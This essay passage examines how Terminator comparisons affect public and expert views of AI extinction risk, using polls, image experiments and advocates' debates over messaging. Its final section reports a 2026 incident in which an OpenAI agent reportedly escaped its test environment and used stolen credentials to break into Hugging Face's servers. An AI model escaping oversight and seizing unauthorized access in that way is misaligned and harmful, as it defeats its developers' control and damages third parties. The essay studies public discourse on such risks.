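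Surveys have linked science-fiction viewing to greater support for gene editing and robotic space probes. For AI, Brewer and colleagues (2022) found that the link between viewing and changes in support depended on other conditions.

Reminding the fans in Young and Carpenter's study of the films increased their opposition to armed robots, whereas the silliness heuristic would predict a decrease. But an armed robot looks like something from a Terminator film, so the comparison is easy to picture. Software that harms people by following the wrong objective looks much less like the film, and the same reminder might make warnings about it seem more far-fetched.

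### How seriously the public takes the danger

Even before chatbots, surveys of the general public showed little sign of mass ridicule. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 British adults about AI, and 622 of them described it as they would to a friend. A quarter of these mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. These counts may understate the films' influence, because people can absorb an idea from a film without naming it, and respondents were asked to describe AI, not its dangers.

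Cave and colleagues also asked about an "Uprising", in which AI might enable computers to become more powerful than people. Of those who had heard of AI, 44 per cent knew this idea and 45 per cent were concerned about it. Thirty per cent thought it likely to come true, and 16 per cent thought it unlikely. When people volunteered a feeling about AI in their descriptions, they often used a single word such as "scary" or "creepy".

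In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 25 per cent were not. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents, so the widespread concern doesn't mean that most Americans share the researchers' picture of the danger. But 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

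Politics now seems to affect people's answers more than any film does. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups have had decades to see the same films, so something else must explain why their views diverged.

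These polls make it hard to argue that Terminator imagery has stopped the public from taking extinction risk from AI seriously, but they cannot show what people would think if newspapers had never printed the pictures. It is also easy to express concern in a poll, and someone who says they are "somewhat concerned" may still not take the subject seriously when a colleague brings it up.

### Ridicule and lost credibility

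The experiments measure whether people support AI, fear it or want to restrict it. They don't measure whether the pictures make AI safety researchers and their arguments look ridiculous, which is what the researchers complain about. A reader may find the picture frightening and still think the researcher is a crank, and an official may worry in private but avoid the subject because colleagues would laugh. Garvey and Maskal's scores for the tone of news articles don't measure credibility either.

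No published experiment appears to have tested whether Terminator imagery makes a warning about AI, or the person giving it, less credible. Researchers could easily find out by giving people the same article about loss of control with a film still, a photograph of the scientist giving the warning, or no picture. They could then ask whether the scientist seems competent, whether the problem deserves public money, and whether the reader would feel comfortable raising it with an employer. If readers are using the silliness heuristic, the film still should lower all of these scores, perhaps the last one most, even if it also makes people more afraid.

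The experiments so far have recruited members of the general public, so Sandberg's claim about important people remains untested. The nearest evidence comes from arms control. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading figures in the campaign against killer robots and attended its main events. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a blog post on the same subject, she suggested that the silliness of science fiction can be useful among specialists, because jokes about it calm heated arguments and help people with opposing views feel that they belong to the same group. She also thought that most of the science-fiction framing came from the media and independent bloggers, and little of it from the campaign groups.

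Her observation covers only people who had already agreed to discuss the weapons. AI safety researchers worry about losing the people who stay away because the subject sounds like a film. The researchers' own experience has a similar gap, since they remember the journalists and colleagues who laughed at them but seldom learn why a funder turned them down or an official never replied. Asking the funders and officials may not help much either, because, according to the reply beneath Sandberg's essay, people sometimes admit that they dismissed a "silly" risk that came true but never admit that they laughed.

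## Refusing, replacing or embracing the comparison

People who warn about extinction risk from AI have to say whether they mean something like the Terminator, and they have little evidence about which answer works. Many say no, others try to supply better pictures and stories, and a few have argued for saying yes.

### Saying no

Russell's no-Terminator rule applies to editors. With audiences, researchers rely on saying something like "it's not like Terminator" early enough to prevent laughter. In an exchange from *The Weeds* that skluug quotes, Yglesias plays a clip from *Terminator 2* and asks Kelsey Piper whether the danger is real. Piper answers that it doesn't look much like the film, and that crazy science fiction has damaged work on AI risk by making the subject seem ridiculous. She prefers to compare the danger to Philip Morris, the cigarette company.

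The case for refusing the comparison depends on the audience. Mauricio, who commented on skluug's post, pointed out that most messages reach busy people who decide quickly whether an idea deserves serious discussion. Many machine-learning engineers and policy staff were already sceptical in 2022, and their jobs favour people with practical interests. If a speaker mentions a film, they may also suspect that the speaker's worry came from it. Mauricio did not want anyone to say anything false. The danger resembles the films in some ways and differs in others, so a speaker can honestly stress the differences.

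Other commenters thought that accepting the comparison would mislead people about what to do. Someone who pictures an android may think the danger comes from robots, or that engineers can make AI safe by avoiding the mistakes in the films. One commenter complained that the films spend ten minutes on the real problem and three hours undermining it by showing people beat the robots in fights.

The problem with refusing the comparison is that the speaker then describes a machine that is more powerful than people and may kill them all. skluug argues that listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. Researchers can disown the time travel and the one-liners, but people find the plot silly largely because a machine wipes out humanity, which the researchers believe could happen.

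In the post, skluug also called refusal "fundamentally dishonest". He suspected that most speakers start from the wish not to sound silly and, because people think the film is silly, say the danger is nothing like it. After reading the comments, skluug admitted that the charge was too idealistic, since whether one thing is "like" another is largely a matter of judgement. The practical objection still stands, because people who hear "no, not like Terminator" may come away with no picture of the danger. Comparing AI to a cigarette company, for example, shows how an organization can do great harm without hating its customers, but nobody hearing the comparison would guess that the speaker was worried about extinction.

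The view that engineers and officials respond better to sober language is still a guess. Mauricio called it an intuition, and another commenter suggested hiring marketing firms to test different messages on focus groups.

### Other pictures and other stories

In December 2021, a group of British organizations launched Better Images of AI, a picture library that offers editors alternatives to robot pictures. According to infoDOCKET's *Better Images of AI Launches a Free Stock Image Library* (2021), the non-profit We and AI coordinates it, and the BBC's research department contributes research and artistic advice. The first pictures illustrated how computers process images and language, and the "click workers" who label data for machine learning. Anyone can use the pictures for free if they credit them properly. A picture by Kathryn Conrad in Better Images of AI's *Images of AI library* shows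 students at computers with a retinal scanner on the screens.

AI4Media, a European research network, found that searches for pictures of AI turned up shiny humanoid robots, glowing blue brains "or the Terminator". It commissioned three artists and held an open call, which together added 14 pictures to the library, on subjects such as human labour and the extraction of raw materials. Google DeepMind pays artists for similar work through *Visualising AI*, which also aims to correct the narrow range of people and places in stock pictures.

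The library's founders object to pictures of sentient robots mainly because the pictures "mask the accountability of the humans" who develop the technology (Better Images of AI, 2023). They also say such pictures suggest robots where there are none and may spread fear. This objection is closer to Bryson's than to that of AI safety researchers, who want readers to be worried. A photograph of a data labeller suits an article about working conditions, but it would do little to explain why a machine might resist being switched off. There is no sign yet that the library has changed what newspapers print. Pictures of robots became less common in the German press between 2019 and 2023, but the researchers who counted them attributed the decline to ChatGPT.

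Image generators have also made the stock robot picture easier to get, since editors no longer need a film studio or picture agency. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argued that people using AI to oppress and kill others are a greater worry than AI killing everyone. VentureBeat, the technology site that published the piece, illustrated it with a robot staring at knives, made with ChatGPT's image generator. The credit line doesn't include the prompt, so an editor may have asked for a robot.

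The report from the Royal Society's workshops concluded that trying to control public narratives is "neither achievable nor desirable", and recommended widening the range of stories instead. Participants suggested comparing AI with the intelligence of an ant colony or with a business, in which many people together do what none could do alone. They also wanted stories about ordinary uses of AI and a more varied group of storytellers. The Royal Society advised researchers to use well-known films as "recognisable hooks", starting with the film, showing how implausible it is and then explaining what AI can really do.

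Starting with *The Terminator* suits a speaker who thinks the danger is unreal. An AI safety researcher who does so has to explain that only some of the film is implausible, which takes longer and is easier to misquote. The two speakers also want different things from the audience. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the announcement of the report, says the purpose of more varied portrayals is to secure "public confidence in the potential of the technology".

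In a workshop discussion of nuclear power, some participants thought that public fear had helped to make safety part of the industry's culture. The Royal Society concluded that even extreme fear can do some good if it leads people to consider safety early. It was at least as worried about extreme hope. In 1954 the head of the American atomic agency promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics were still quoting the promise decades later.

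Academics who study the future of AI also want less dramatic stories. In the summer of 2020, researchers interviewed 25 of them, from fields including computing, literature and education. The academics thought the best-known stories present AI either as a cure for the world's problems or as a threat to everyone, and they saw too few stories about what people might want from AI in their daily lives. One said that superintelligence makes for vivid stories, but that being easy to talk about doesn't make it the greatest risk. A scientist among them suggested testing a story by replacing "AI" with "software" and checking whether it still makes sense.

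That test helps separate a plausible danger, such as software pursuing the wrong objective, from film villainy, such as software coming to hate us. But these were specialists' opinions about what the public hears, and the team did not ask the public. The interviewers also recognized that quieter stories attract less attention.

*Slaughterbots*, by contrast, attracted attention easily. Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released the short film in November 2017 and showed it at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. It begins with an executive on stage presenting a palm-sized drone. The drone recognizes a face, flies at it and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and student activists. Russell appears at the end to explain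 that the film only combines and miniaturizes technologies that already exist.

The film replaced the android with a more realistic weapon, but it was still another frightening story about AI. Its danger also differs from the one in *The Terminator*. People choose the victims and the drones attack them as instructed, without rebelling or misunderstanding. That made the film a good argument for its purpose, a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it does nothing to explain misalignment. Viewers who already thought AI risk meant killer robots would have come away more convinced.

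### Saying yes

skluug imagined being asked Piper's question and answering "Yes. That is for real", apart from the time travel. Rogue AI makes a believable film plot, skluug argues, for the same two reasons that it is a real concern. People may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. Anyone who has seen the films already understands both points, so a speaker who begins by rejecting the comparison fails to use that knowledge and makes the audience feel stupid. skluug advises people whose position sounds crazy to admit with good humour that it does, and then stick to it.

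Yglesias agreed, partly because he thought few people would ever read a serious book on the subject. He admitted that he had only skimmed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* himself. In *The case for Terminator analogies* he wrote a model conversation for a safety researcher at a party. Another guest asks whether the job is about something like the Terminator. The researcher answers "Basically!" and immediately explains that the worry is Skynet's decision that humanity was the threat, not androids with shotguns. When the guest says it sounds weird, the researcher agrees and recommends Bostrom's book.

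After the first word, this is close to what Piper said. Both speakers dismiss the gunfights and worry about what a powerful machine might do, but Yglesias's researcher keeps the listener's interest before correcting the picture. That method requires a second sentence to make the correction, which a film still at the top of an article doesn't have. So a researcher could follow Yglesias's advice at a party and still support Russell's rule for newspapers.

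Yglesias also argued that safety researchers should embrace the films because AI researchers who dismiss the danger find them so annoying. That annoyance is poor evidence, because it shows only that those researchers expect the films to frighten people. In the image experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, any frightening effect was small.

He would have liked more films too. A hit adaptation of Isaac Asimov's detective novel *The Caves of Steel*, in which robots obey three built-in laws, would give journalists a reason to explain why such laws wouldn't work, and some of the audience would go on to read about misalignment. For example, machines that strictly followed a rule against allowing any human to come to harm would constantly interfere to prevent the slightest risk. Applying the rule more loosely would require human judgement, which nobody knows how to program.

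This has one encouraging precedent. skluug quotes Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, on how the search for dangerous asteroids won political support in the United States. The media widely reported a comet hitting Jupiter in 1994, and two 1998 films about objects hitting the Earth, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, made a great impression on the public. Both parties supported the search, and astronomers have since completed much of it.

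Ord said only that the films "coincided" with this support. The public had already seen a real collision, so nobody can tell how much the films added. The case was also politically easy, because no company profits from increasing the risk, and astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their paths. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks. With AI, the order was reversed, because the film came out decades before there was a real event to compare it with.

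In a follow-up to the post, skluug traced much of the disagreement to who has to act. If AI companies can solve the problem alone or with help from charities and universities, a few thousand specialists matter most and Mauricio's advice is sound. If it will take public money on the scale of green-energy subsidies or the Apollo programme, voters have to understand the problem and will need a simple version of it. skluug thought the field was still at the stage of charities and universities in 2022. Public concern about climate change had also followed agreement among scientists, which did not yet exist on AI risk, so appealing to voters might have been premature.

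The two audiences are not fully separate, however. skluug suspected that many experts stayed away from AI safety because the work would seem strange to their friends and families. An engineer can't explain instrumental convergence to everyone at a party, and a short explanation will sound like science fiction whatever the wording.

There is little direct experience of how the comparison affects listeners. Aryeh Englander, who had often explained AI risk to newcomers, reported that the Terminator did not usually make the risk seem less plausible to them. In his experience, most people easily set aside the time travel and the robots, and the film made real a danger that might have seemed like an abstract puzzle. He had repeated the usual complaints about Skynet himself before he saw *Terminator 2*, and was embarrassed by how close the film came to his own concerns. This is one person's impression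 of people who were willing to listen, so it doesn't address Mauricio's point about those who are not.

### After "Skynet Day"

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *James Cameron tried to warn us*, an Associated Press story republished by Fortune, Kellman and Bahr (2026) reported that people were calling 22 July "Skynet Day". They wrote that Skynet now looked more like a forecast than pure speculation, but that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

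Kellman and Bahr extended the comparison in their article from the OpenAI agent to Lavender, an Israeli military system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. A Reddit user had joked that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name. They also recalled that in 2016 Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" over weapons that could decide whom to kill before people had agreed on any rules. Readers who think of both systems as Skynet may not notice that they call for different remedies, since the agent escaped its developers' control while Lavender does what an army wants.

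James Cameron, who directed and co-wrote the first two films, has tended to worry about military AI. He told Canada's CTV in 2023 that "the weaponization of AI is the biggest danger", because it would leave no way to de-escalate. A commenter on skluug's post found earlier remarks in which he expected a real Skynet to bring people down with faked videos and the loss of privacy. By 2024 he was calling the Skynet problem "an actual thing". Kellman and Bahr doubt that he meant the original film as a warning, since the idea reportedly came from a fever dream while he had food poisoning. His producer and co-writer, Gale Anne Hurd, came closer to the safety researchers' concern when she proposed that engineers take an oath, as doctors do, that explicitly addresses unintended consequences.

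After the break-in, Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his colleagues to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident", without mentioning a film. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander answers people who took comfort from how little damage the agent had done. He compares the incident to the first cough of a cancer patient, the first bomb at Pearl Harbor and the first cloud of a hurricane. These comparisons suit his argument better than Skynet does because each begins with something minor, whereas the first attack in the films kills three billion people.

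An employee of an AI safety organization used the Terminator comparison in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer recalls thinking it "a ridiculous notion" that an AI would try to escape during a laboratory test. Years of reading about the danger had been intellectually convincing, but it didn't feel real until AI systems attempted something that the writer called "nascent skynet level". Ridicule had evidently affected someone who worked in the field and knew the arguments. One post can't show how common this was, but it supports Sandberg's claim that education doesn't protect people from the silliness heuristic.

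In September the press applied the film's name to researchers who had not used it in the statements that made news. Franzen reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that one such warning had reverberated through Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington and might complicate Anthropic's stock-market listing. Investors and officials had evidently paid attention despite the label in the headline.

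Steven Greenhut used the films to calm people down in the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), joking that people steeped in dystopian films might feel like building a bunker after the resignation. Two days later NPR broadcast *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026), a discussion of killer AI in the cinema that introduced the old films as feeling "more real than ever". Euronews followed in October with *The 'Terminator scenario'* (2026), an interview about how realistic an AI apocalypse was, and kept the film's name in its German and Polish headlines.

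Mauricio had expected the comparison to put off policy staff, among others, yet some policy writers now choose it themselves. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026), published five months before the break-in, recommends *The Terminator* to policymakers as a thought experiment about governments that notice a new danger too late or fail to act on it. That is a sensible use of the plot, and it doesn't depend on robots. But the commentary presents these failures as a problem "if AI becomes sentient", and the OpenAI agent did not need to be sentient to break into another company's servers.
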